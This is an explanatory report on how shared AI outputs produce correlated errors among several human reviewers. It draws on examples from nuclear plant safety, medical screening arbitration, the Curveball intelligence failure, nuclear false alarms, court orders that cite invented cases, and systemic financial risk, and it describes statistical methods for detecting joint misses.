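Suppose the plant has a typical warning procedure. Someone notices a sign of trouble and reports it, a second person corroborates the report, a reviewer weighs the evidence, and the plant manager decides whether to act. An error in the AI summary can stop this sequence at any point.

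| Step | What normally triggers it | How the shared summary can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A sign that something is wrong | The summary omits the failed valve test, so nobody sees the sign |
| Reporting | A belief that the sign matters | The engineer remembers trouble with the valve last year, but the summary lists no fault, so the engineer lets it go |
| Corroboration | A report | The safety officer looks for the fault in the summary and does not find it |
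| Review | A corroborated report, or a disagreement | The reviewer sees one vague worry and a summary that contradicts it |
| Decision | The reviewer's recommendation | The manager has read the same summary and sees no reason to question the advice to restart |

Many warnings fail at the first step because nobody raises an alarm. In the earlier example with three reviewers, 0.8% of all hazards would go unreported without the AI. With the AI, that share falls to about 0.02% for the hazards it catches, which are most of them, and rises to 44% for the few it misses. As a result, about 99% of unreported hazards are ones the AI missed.

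Requiring corroboration adds to the problem. At least two of the three reviewers report 99% of the hazards that the summary includes, but only about 15% of those it omits. Only one reviewer reports another 42% of the omitted hazards, so those warnings lack corroboration.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that regulators who use AI to review the safety of nuclear plants may come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no problem, when the system may be unable to detect it. These reviews can last months, which gives reviewers time to check the AI's output but also time to get used to a tool that is usually right. Each member of a team may also assume that someone else has checked the output. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Regulators have made little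 use of AI so far, so Stein's argument about nuclear reviews is a prediction.

Later reviews offer little protection if each reviewer receives the same AI output. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined military operation in which an AI system ranks targets, proposes ways to strike them and estimates the harm to civilians. An analyst, a commander and a military lawyer all use that estimate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such a system narrows the options before any human considers them. If the estimate were too low, the lawyer could apply the law correctly and still approve a strike that an accurate estimate would have ruled out.

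### Disagreement as a trigger

Many organisations use arbitration, in which a third person looks at a case only if the first two disagree. This saves work, but the third person never sees a case on which the first two made the same mistake.

A rule that refers disagreements to head office still catches some shared errors, because people do not always follow the AI. The plant's three reviewers disagree about roughly 55% of the hazards that the summary omits, so the rule would catch those. It would miss the 44% that nobody reports.

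*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well arbitration corrects an AI system's errors. The study used 6,904 photographs of the fundus, the back of the eye, which three retina specialists had each assessed without seeing the AI's output. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the AI and one specialist had given the first two opinions and another specialist had settled their disagreements. The ranges in the table show how the results varied with the choice of specialists.

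| Disease | AI false alarms that arbitration corrected | AI misses that arbitration corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 64–94% of 358 | 3–30% of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90–97% of 72 | 46–54% of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 99.6–100% of 492 | 0 or 1 of 2 |

Baek and colleagues note that arbitration can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. If the AI and the first specialist both miss a diseased eye, they agree and the case does not go to arbitration. If the first specialist sees the disease, the case goes to arbitration, but the arbitrator may side with the AI. The correction rates combine both failures, so some of the uncorrected misses did go to arbitration.

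The specialists had not seen the AI's opinion, so their misses probably overlapped with the AI's because some eyes are hard for everyone to judge. Macular degeneration seems to have been especially hard, since one specialist saw it in 17.4% of the photographs and another in 7.8%. If specialists saw the AI's opinion first, automation bias could increase the overlap.

These results do not show that the AI made screening worse. For macular degeneration, the procedure with AI found 84% to 95% of cases, depending on the specialists, compared with 84.5% for the three specialists without it. The procedure with AI raised more false alarms but roughly halved the number of human readings. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI system.

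A study of computer security found a similar weakness in a procedure that uses disagreement between two AI systems. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two classifiers rate the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic. When the classifiers disagreed, the procedure used the more severe rating. Both classifiers were wrong on 13.4% of the records, whereas both would have been wrong on 3.8% if their errors had been independent. In 90.6% of the cases where the procedure rated a threat too low, the classifiers had agreed.

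That percentage is high partly because the rule had already corrected most of the low ratings that involved disagreement, the only kind it could correct. The study's other figures imply that, before the rule took effect, the classifiers had agreed on about 41% of the threats rated too low.

McDonnell and colleagues also found that a better classifier can make disagreement a weaker trigger for escalation. When they replaced one of the two classifiers with a larger version, its accuracy rose by about half a percentage point, but the classifiers disagreed less often (13.8% of the time instead of 15.3%). The share of all records on which the procedure rated a threat too low rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. These changes are small, and the study involved no people. But if people followed a better AI system more often, they would also disagree with one another less.

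### The paradox of unanimity

A manager who sees three matching opinions will usually feel more confident than one who sees two. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that beyond a certain point, more agreement can be a reason for less confidence. Sasahara and colleagues call this the paradox of unanimity.

Gunn and colleagues give the example of a police line-up, in which witnesses try to pick out the person they saw commit a crime. In a fair line-up, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if the suspect is innocent. Suppose 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up, the probability of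 guilt after a run of witnesses all pick the suspect is as follows.

| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | If no line-ups are biased | If 1% of line-ups are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 59% |

Because memory is unreliable, ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, compared with 35% of the time at a biased line-up. If 1% of line-ups are biased, bias is the more likely explanation when ten witnesses agree, so their agreement is weak evidence of guilt. No number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Gunn and colleagues point out that an ancient Jewish court acquitted defendants whom its judges unanimously condemned.

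The paradox applies only where independent people would normally differ. If the plant is sound, three careful reviewers will all approve the restart, so their agreement is no cause for suspicion. But three people who separately read 300 pages would probably raise somewhat different queries. If all three raise the same two minor points in the same order, it is more likely that they read the same summary.

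People find this kind of reasoning difficult. *Too Good to Be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2020) describes a planned experiment in which people would guess, alone or in groups of three, whether the correct answer was red or blue. Their evidence would be coloured signals that could be correlated, so too many of one colour could be misleading. According to the abstract of the published study, participants performed poorly overall, and groups did little better or worse than individuals. Asking a committee to interpret its own unanimity may therefore not help much.

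Organisations can also mistakenly treat agreement as a goal. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), a proposal for how hospitals should oversee AI, advises against trying to maximise agreement between doctors and an AI system, because the two may agree on a wrong answer as well as a right one. A hospital that praised its staff for a high rate of agreement would discourage the objections that its procedures depend on.

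### False alarms that look confirmed

A shared source can also make a false alarm look well supported. Suppose the plant's summary wrongly reports a crack in a pressure vessel. The engineer mentions the crack in an email, the safety officer enters it in the hazard log, and a shift supervisor calls the manager about it. The manager now has three reports that seem independent, but all of them come from the same sentence in the summary.

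A rule that requires two reports before a shutdown is meant to filter out individual mistakes. Suppose three people read the same AI summary, which wrongly reports a fault in 2% of fault-free files. Each person repeats its false reports 70% of the time and makes no other false reports, so each raises a false alarm on 1.4% of fault-free files. If these false alarms were independent, two or more people would raise one on about 0.06% of those files. Because they share the summary, they do so on 1.6%, which is more often than any one person does. When one person repeats the AI's mistake, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the other two will too.

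Someone at the plant can inspect the vessel, but the danger is greater when people must act before they can check. In a policy brief on military AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a faulty system could introduce bad information into decisions during a crisis and so make a conflict worse without anyone intending it. The brief describes a possible scenario and does not measure its likelihood. Separate reports of the same false threat would add to the danger, because officials might take them as the confirmation they were waiting for.

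### Checking a report with the AI that wrote it

As a precaution, the plant manager may ask the AI whether its summary is accurate. If the manager gives it only the summary, the AI has nothing to compare it with and cannot detect the missing valve test. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that an AI reviewer that sees only a program's code can check whether the code is consistent, but not whether it does what the customer wanted.

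The manager could instead give the AI the whole file and ask for a fresh check. A second run would catch most random omissions but none that recur in every run. If the missing valve test is a recurring omission, the manager would have a second clean result for the same faulty valve.

A different AI system may do better, but its errors are unlikely to be fully independent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same set of claims. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.25, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. According to the study, errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote, which is closer to the manager's situation.

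An AI checker may also repeat what the person has just told it. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors and an AI model each listed possible diagnoses. In a later analysis of 58 sampled cases, the model's list contained all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. Many of the repeated diagnoses may have been correct, but a doctor who shows the model a diagnosis and then sees it on the model's list has weaker evidence for it than if the model had listed it independently.

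### The lone dissenter

Someone who notices a problem may still not report it. Suppose a technician thinks a valve is faulty, but three colleagues say it is sound. Each of the four is right 80% of the time on such questions, and the valve was initially equally likely to be faulty or sound. If all four judged independently, the technician's chance of being right is only about 6%. If the three colleagues are repeating one summary that is right 80% of the time, the chance is 50%.

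A technician who does not know where colleagues got their information may have a sensible reason to stay quiet, even without pressure from anyone. The manager then loses the only evidence that did not come from the summary.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how agreement among AI advisers affects people who start with a different view. In online experiments, 348 participants made predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. When most or all of the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

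The participants were making predictions about strangers and had no colleague to contradict or production schedule to delay. A technician at work would probably feel more pressure. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, report a similar concern from a workshop where experts discussed an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They suggest that an intelligence analyst might hesitate to challenge an AI system with a reputation for knowing everything. One expert compared having such a system in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

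The dissenter's warning can also disappear when someone combines the opinions into one. If a system reports only that the reviewers found the plant safe, the manager will not know that one of them had doubts. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that systems which merge several AI answers keep a minority warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. The same precaution would make sense for human opinions.

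### Warnings that only the AI raises

The strongest reason to think AI could improve these procedures is that it can detect things people miss. Chivvis and Kavanagh also suggest an AI adviser could challenge a group's assumptions, propose options nobody had considered and look for weaknesses in a favoured plan. Like their warning about deference, this suggestion comes from a discussion among experts, not a test.

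Breast screening provides better evidence. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women in Britain's National Health Service to test the effect of replacing the second of two readers with an AI system. Pairs drawn from 22 human readers then arbitrated the cases that each screening centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The researchers knew which women had later developed cancer, so they could see whether the AI raised warnings that the original readers had not.

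The procedure flagged some mammograms from women whose cancers were found only later, either through symptoms before the next screening or at that screening three years afterwards, but arbitrators dismissed most of those warnings. The table shows how often the procedure flagged these mammograms.

| When the cancer came to light | Two human readers, before arbitration | Human and AI, before arbitration | Two human readers, after arbitration | Human and AI, after arbitration |
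|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. They often had good reasons, since about 93% of the cases they saw involved no cancer, and they correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases with a recorded cancer location, the AI had failed to mark the cancer correctly. Overall, the procedure with AI still did about as well as the one with two human readers and needed far fewer human readings.

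In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing one of two human readers with AI raised cancer detection before arbitration from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at centres that arbitrate every suspected cancer. But one human and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found, 35 of them high-risk. Using AI also required 60% more arbitration readings, and a heavier workload could make arbitrators quicker to dismiss a warning.

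People in these studies examined the original images, as the medical trainees did in the experiments, whereas reviewers at the plant read the summary instead of the file. An AI system can add a trigger to a procedure when it works alongside people, but it can remove several triggers if it supplies all their information. Evidence that AI catches cancers people miss is therefore a weak reason to expect an AI summary to make a group of reviewers more alert.

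An organisation can also let the AI start the procedure without waiting for a person to object. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI gives the mammogram its highest risk score, the case goes to a meeting where both radiologists and a programme director can see the AI's result, even if neither radiologist saw anything suspicious. This can bring a cancer that both radiologists missed to the meeting, but not one that the AI missed too.

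## Where has a shared source misled several decision-makers at once?

The best-documented cases did not involve AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one informant's false claims helped convince US intelligence agencies, and through them senior officials, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The AI cases in court records are smaller and mostly involve invented legal citations that passed from a draft into a judge's order. Financial regulators worry about errors on a far larger scale, but that risk has not yet produced a comparable case.

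When several people accept the same mistake, a shared source is the cause to the extent that people with separate information would have noticed the problem. If each person would have missed it even with separate information, for example because nobody checked, the cause is carelessness.

### One informant and Iraq's biological weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Their earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. After the war, investigators found no such weapons, and President George W. Bush appointed a commission to explain the error. Its *Case Study* on Iraq, published in 2005, traces the change in the estimates largely to an Iraqi asylum seeker, code-named Curveball, who described mobile factories for biological agents.

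Prados (2007) recounts in *The Record on Curveball* that the informant Curveball told his story to German intelligence, which passed it on but did not let US officers question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service issued almost 100 reports based on his account. Three other informants supplied one report each. The October 2002 estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", which hid how much of it came from one man.

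The other informants added little. The CIA had judged one of them a fabricator months earlier, but the Pentagon service never recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Another withdrew his story in 2003.

Several checks could have exposed Curveball.

| Check | Why it did not stop the claim |
|---|---|
| Vetting by the Pentagon service | The service saw itself as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to judge whether he was truthful |
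| Analysts' review of his story | They found it detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed |
| Images of a site he described | They showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took, but analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall as a deception |
| A US official's meeting with him in May 2000 | The official noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, which the Germans had said he did not speak, but analysts discounted these doubts |
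| A second foreign intelligence service | It warned in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but officially continued to support his reporting |
| Secretary of State Colin Powell's review before his speech to the United Nations | His team spent days checking the speech at CIA headquarters, but nobody there told them about the doubts |

Powell and other senior officials saw many reports that seemed to support one another. Their main problem was that nearly all of the reports came from the same person, and they could not tell. Powell told the United Nations that an eyewitness account had been "corroborated by other sources". The commission observes that the president's daily briefings could create the same impression, because a steady run of reports on one topic looks like confirmation even if they share a source.

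The analysts, by contrast, had evidence against Curveball and explained it away. After the 1991 Gulf War, they had discovered that Iraq's weapons programmes were much larger than they had thought, and from then on they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. The agencies were also wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme, where their main evidence was a purchase of aluminium tubes, not Curveball's story. A shared assumption therefore caused some of the errors, and a truthful second informant might not have changed the analysts' minds. Still, it was because of Curveball's story that they went from saying Iraq could have biological weapons to saying it had them.

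CIA officers still disagree about who received warnings. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said that the night before Powell's speech he told CIA director George Tenet not to use Curveball's material. According to Prados, Tenet remembered a call in which he only asked for a phone number. Whichever account is right, the doubts inside the CIA did not reach Powell.

After the invasion, US forces found two trailers that looked as if they might be the mobile factories. Officials showed photographs of them to Curveball, who said some components resembled those he had described. This was much like asking an AI system to confirm its own summary, because the confirmation came from the same source as the original claim. A CIA assessment presented the trailers as evidence of a hidden weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making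 hydrogen.

The agencies' claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger also had a shared source. It rested mainly on three reports from a foreign intelligence service, and the CIA eventually concluded that all three were based on the same forged documents. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies of the documents, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. Close reading was enough to find errors. One document, for example, referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA could have examined the documents months earlier, and the State Department's intelligence bureau had already warned that they might be fake, but analysts kept answering officials' questions from the original reports.

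### Three nuclear false alarms

In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training program got into the live warning computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, and appeared as a real attack on screens at several command posts. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false counts of incoming missiles on screens at US command posts. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no attack.

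In both cases, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens. The officers could work around it because they could still find out what each sensor had detected.

The third alarm occurred in the Soviet Union in September 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with so few, and he knew that the system was new and largely untested. He concluded that it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken unusual sunlight through clouds for missiles.

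Petrov's reasons for doubt came from outside the warning system. If he had followed his instructions, his superiors would have received the false alarm from an officer as well as a machine, and might have given it more weight. They reprimanded him for breaking the rules. An organisation cannot rely on officers like Petrov, because it does not know in advance who will doubt an alarm, and doubting a real attack could be disastrous.

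### Dual phenomenology

Under a rule called *dual phenomenology*, the US military must confirm a missile attack with two different kinds of sensor before the country launches a retaliatory strike. The United States mainly uses infrared satellites and radar, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026). The satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radar detects radio waves that bounce off the missile. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite but not radar.

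The rule works only if the sensors' errors are close to independent. If each kind of sensor falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. However, the rule also misses more real attacks. If each kind detects 95% of them, both will detect only about 90%.

An AI system could combine the two feeds and give officers a single verdict. Richter and Tom explain that such a system can smooth out errors in one sensor, keep working if a sensor fails and respond faster. It may therefore be more accurate than either sensor alone, but officers who see only its verdict no longer have two confirmations. Suppose the AI wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000, a tenth as often as either sensor. Officers who relied on it alone would still face a false alarm about every 27 years. These rates are illustrative,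 since the real ones are secret.

The AI would sit between the sensors and the people, where the faults of 1979 and 1980 also occurred. Officers could still catch its mistakes if they had access to what each sensor had detected and time to check it. Higgins (2025) estimates in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that US leaders might have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Richter and Tom expect that under such pressure, operators may trust a confident combined verdict instead of waiting for two separate ones.

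In their article on China, Richter and Tom say they think the country probably lacks a firm dual-phenomenology rule, but that this is hard to judge with much confidence. Their evidence is indirect. Researchers with links to China's armed forces have published studies on combining sensor data with machine learning, but these studies do not show how the military would decide to launch.

A military could combine the feeds and keep dual phenomenology by treating the combined verdict as advice and still requiring a separate report from each kind of sensor. It could also use one algorithm for the satellites and another for the radars, and show officers both results. Messmer points out that AI might also help by detecting a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time. But cruise missiles and bombers are difficult to confirm in two ways with or without AI, because they give off much less heat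 than ballistic missiles and infrared satellites may not detect them.

### Invented citations in judges' orders

Court records are a useful source of AI cases because they preserve each document, and anyone can check whether a cited case exists. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, in the US state of Georgia, a wife asked a court to set aside a divorce judgment. She said her husband had not made a proper effort to find her before he gave notice of the divorce by publishing it. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

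The appeal court's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025), partly explains how two invented cases ended up in the judge's order. The husband's lawyer had cited both cases in an earlier filing and also appears to have drafted the order. Two careless people working separately would not have invented the same two cases, so the ones in the order almost certainly came from the lawyer's work.

The lawyer should have looked up the cases before citing them, the wife's side could have challenged them before the ruling, and the judge should have checked them before adopting the order. The wife exposed the error on appeal. The husband's lawyer replied with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were to cases that did not exist or were irrelevant. The appeal court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could.

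AI probably invented the cases, but this is not proven. The appeal court made no finding on who or what put them into the order, and said it could only speculate about how the lawyer had prepared the brief. It cited a study of models that are now old and noted that the share of false citations was consistent with a language model. That is weak evidence, because the share also includes real cases that the lawyer misused.

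The judge's failure also differs from the joint miss at the plant, because the false citations were in plain view and a judge can look up a case in minutes. The lawyer and the judge made the same mistake because they relied on the same draft, and neither of them found it because both were careless.

A federal case in Mississippi provides firmer evidence of AI use. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case, attributed four phrases to the law that it does not contain, and cited statements from four people who do not appear in the court's records.

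Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the draft had entered the public record without his office's usual review. By his account, the second reader never had the chance to find the errors. The state's lawyers reported the problems two days after the order. They had an advantage over a reader who knew only the draft, because they knew who was suing their clients and what the law said.

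The correction is more worrying, because the replacement order from Wingate's court still cited a case that does not exist. By then the court knew that the original was unreliable, so a missing first review cannot explain why the false citation survived. The new version appears to have started from the faulty draft, so whoever corrected it may have fixed the reported errors and trusted the rest. In October 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled Wingate's later ruling against the law and gave the case to another judge.

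In the same month as Wingate's first order, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a New Jersey securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations in it. Neals later attributed the errors to an intern who had used ChatGPT. Here too, the lawyer who reported the errors knew the real cases and had not relied on the draft.

Courts depend heavily on opposing lawyers to find such mistakes, so it matters whether those lawyers also use AI. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used it. The two sides did not necessarily make the same error, since opponents have different aims and ask different questions. Each side also still gains by exposing anything the other has invented. But if each relies on AI to check the other's citations, both may fail to open the original cases.

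Some judges have responded with new rules. Eleven days after the decision in *Shahid*, Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025) set rules for certifying citations in one Georgia judge's division, including citations in orders that lawyers draft for the judge. Certification may make lawyers more careful, but it does not add a second person to look up the cases.

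There are probably more cases than the known ones. People find an invented citation when they have a reason to look it up, and many orders go unchallenged.

### Government, medicine and targeting

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found non-existent citations behind the US health department's policy on teenage pregnancy. Several officials would normally review such a policy before publication, so they may all have missed the same errors. But this does not prove that AI invented the citations, or that the officials all relied on the same draft rather than just not checking.

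In medicine, the best evidence still comes from experiments, such as those in which radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions. To show that a shared AI error had misled several doctors in a real case, investigators would need to know what the AI displayed, which doctors saw it and what each thought beforehand, but the patient's file might record only that they all reached the same diagnosis.

Military cases also leave it unclear whether a shared source misled several people at once. Messmer mentions the US Patriot missile defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were supervising it. She also cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies targets, had a high error rate and that its operators had too little time to check its recommendations. These cases show that human supervision may not stop a machine's mistake, but they don't show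 that several reviewers accepted the same output when separate information would have led at least one of them to object. Lack of time could explain the failures equally well.

### Why financial regulators see a systemic risk

A risk is *systemic* if it threatens the whole financial system and not just single firms. Shared errors can create such a risk even if they do not make any firm less reliable. Suppose each of ten banks has a 2% chance per year of making a serious error in judging borrowers. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more banks make one in the same year is less than one in a million. If all ten follow the same faulty model, the chance is 2%, or once in 50 years. The average number of banks in trouble is the same in both cases, but a financial system can usually cope with one failing bank more easily than with ten.

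Regulators use similar language for three different problems, only one of which is a correlated error in the sense used here.

| Problem | Example | Does anyone have to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong information | Ten banks use models that all underestimate the risk of lending to hotels | Yes |
| Acting alike | Ten funds correctly see bad news and sell the same shares at once | No |
| Same supplier | A cloud provider fails, and ten banks lose their fraud checks | No |

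Most of what regulators said in 2026 was about suppliers and cyberattacks. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". In July, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warned that the most capable AI models give attackers an advantage in the short to medium term, and that Europe depends on AI companies based elsewhere. The Bank of England published a similar warning about cyberattacks on the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

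*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from disruption. Such a plan helps when a bank's AI system stops working, but it may never be used if the system keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers.

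The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 principles for how firms should govern AI and manage its risks (Funcas, 2026). Principles like these apply to each firm separately, so a bank could test its model thoroughly and still not know that nine other banks had bought the same one.

Acting alike can cause a crisis even when everyone has accurate information. In a bank run, customers withdraw their money because they expect others to, and a sound bank can fail as a result. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run. Language models were less prone to it, but their behaviour was more varied and harder to predict. These simulations are evidence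 about how AI systems might act for investors, but they do not test whether people who share an AI adopt its mistakes.

Shared wrong information receives less attention, but regulators have considered it. The ESRB (2025) treats dependence on a few providers, similarity between models and excessive trust in AI as separate features that can add to systemic risk. Separating them is useful because one can occur without the others. For example, two banks can buy different models that make the same mistakes, or run quite different models on the same company's computers.

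The European Central Bank's main study of the subject, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), appeared on 18 November 2026. It draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study finds that firms using the same technology could face shared risks even if they use it for different tasks. For example, a bank might use a language model to assess a company's loan application while a fund uses the same model to decide whether to buy the company's bonds. If the model misreads the company's accounts, both could lose money, although neither would think of the other as using the same tool.

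The study also identifies unreliable models, cyberattacks and dependence on outside providers as risks. It recommends stronger oversight of critical providers, changes to market safeguards and better data on how firms use AI. Of these, better data matter most for correlated errors. Regulators could use a list of each bank's suppliers to identify which banks might lose service in the same outage, but not whether the banks' models tend to misjudge the same borrowers. The closest evidence is still the research on analysts, whose forecast errors grew more alike as they shared more data sources. To test whether AI has the same effect on lending, regulators would need to compare several banks' judgements of the same borrowers with what those borrowers later repaid.

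## How can correlated errors be detected?

To detect correlated errors, an organisation has to compare its people's judgements with known answers, with judgements that others made without the AI, or with a record of what each person relied on. Agreement alone does not show that the judgements are correct. If three reviewers approve the restart of a plant, the approval form looks the same whether the plant is sound or all three have missed a faulty valve.

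Asking reviewers how sure they are helps little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. People were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

### Counting joint misses against known answers

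Suppose the plant takes old inspection files that contain 1,000 hazards, all confirmed by later inspections. An engineer and a safety officer review the files using AI summaries, and each misses 100 hazards. If their errors were independent, they would have about 10 missed hazards in common, but they have 46.

| | Officer missed it | Officer found it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer missed it | 46 | 54 | 100 |
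| Engineer found it | 54 | 846 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The error correlation is (46 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 0.4. Five reviewers with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones under the effective-number formula.

The plant can estimate how far chance could have shifted this result by resampling its data, as Kohli did with AI judges. It would draw a new set of hazards at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the correlation, and do this 10,000 times. With 1,000 hazards, the correlation would mostly fall between about 0.3 and 0.5. With 100 hazards and the same pattern of errors, the range would be roughly 0.15 to 0.75, which is too wide to be of much use.

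The plant could not have found the 46 joint misses in the reviewers' own reports. The two reviewers reported 900 hazards each and 954 between them, with 846 on both lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many turn up in both of two catches, and the same method would put the total number of hazards at 900 × 900 / 846, or about 957. The plant would conclude that only about three hazards had escaped both reviewers. This estimate is too low because the method assumes that the two catches are independent.

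Old files include a hazard only if somebody eventually found it, so they leave out any that everyone is still missing. The true number of joint misses may therefore be higher than 46.

Safety tests of AI systems usually don't measure how much an AI's errors overlap with a person's. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticises a laboratory-safety test that rated AI models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. A person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% would together miss only 6% if their errors were independent, so Radpour wants tests to measure how often both fail. Radpour presents no new data, and the 6% figure assumes the independence that such a test would need to check. With the same error rates, both could miss anywhere from 0% to 20% of hazards.

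### Removing shared difficulty

Some of the 46 joint misses may have happened because those hazards were hard for anyone to see. The plant can estimate how many by shuffling the errors:

1. Ask people who have not seen the AI's output to review the same files, and call a hazard hard if they often disagree about it. Suppose 200 hazards are hard and 800 are easy.
2. Count each reviewer's misses in each group. Suppose the engineer and the officer each missed 60 hard hazards and 40 easy ones.
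3. Reassign each person's misses at random within each group. The engineer still misses 60 hard hazards, but a random 60 out of the 200.
4. Count the joint misses, then repeat the shuffle thousands of times and take the average.

Here the average would be 60 × 60 / 200 = 18 joint misses among the hard hazards and 40 × 40 / 800 = 2 among the easy ones, for a total of 20. Chance alone would produce an average of 10, so difficulty accounts for another 10 joint misses, and the other 26 need a different explanation.

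Kohli shuffled the AI judges' errors 10,000 times in this way, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the real one. The same procedure would work just as well on people.

Difficulty ratings must come from people who did not use the AI. Otherwise the failed valve test would count as hard because the summary left it out, and the error that the shuffle was supposed to find would look like a result of difficulty. Zinner's adjustment for difficulty has the same weakness.

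Broad groups cause the opposite problem. Suppose 60 of the 200 hard hazards are on illegible pages, and both reviewers miss exactly those. The shuffle predicts 18 joint misses among the hard hazards, so the other 42 seem to come from a shared source, even though bad scans caused them all. Finer groups would correct this, but they need more hazards and more people to rate them.

The overlap that remains after a careful shuffle may still have a cause other than the AI, such as the engineer and the officer having had the same training or worked to the same deadline. The plant would next have to check how many of the 46 jointly missed hazards were absent from the summaries. If the summaries omitted 40 of them, and people who read the full files usually found those 40, the summaries are the likely cause.

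### The dissent deficit

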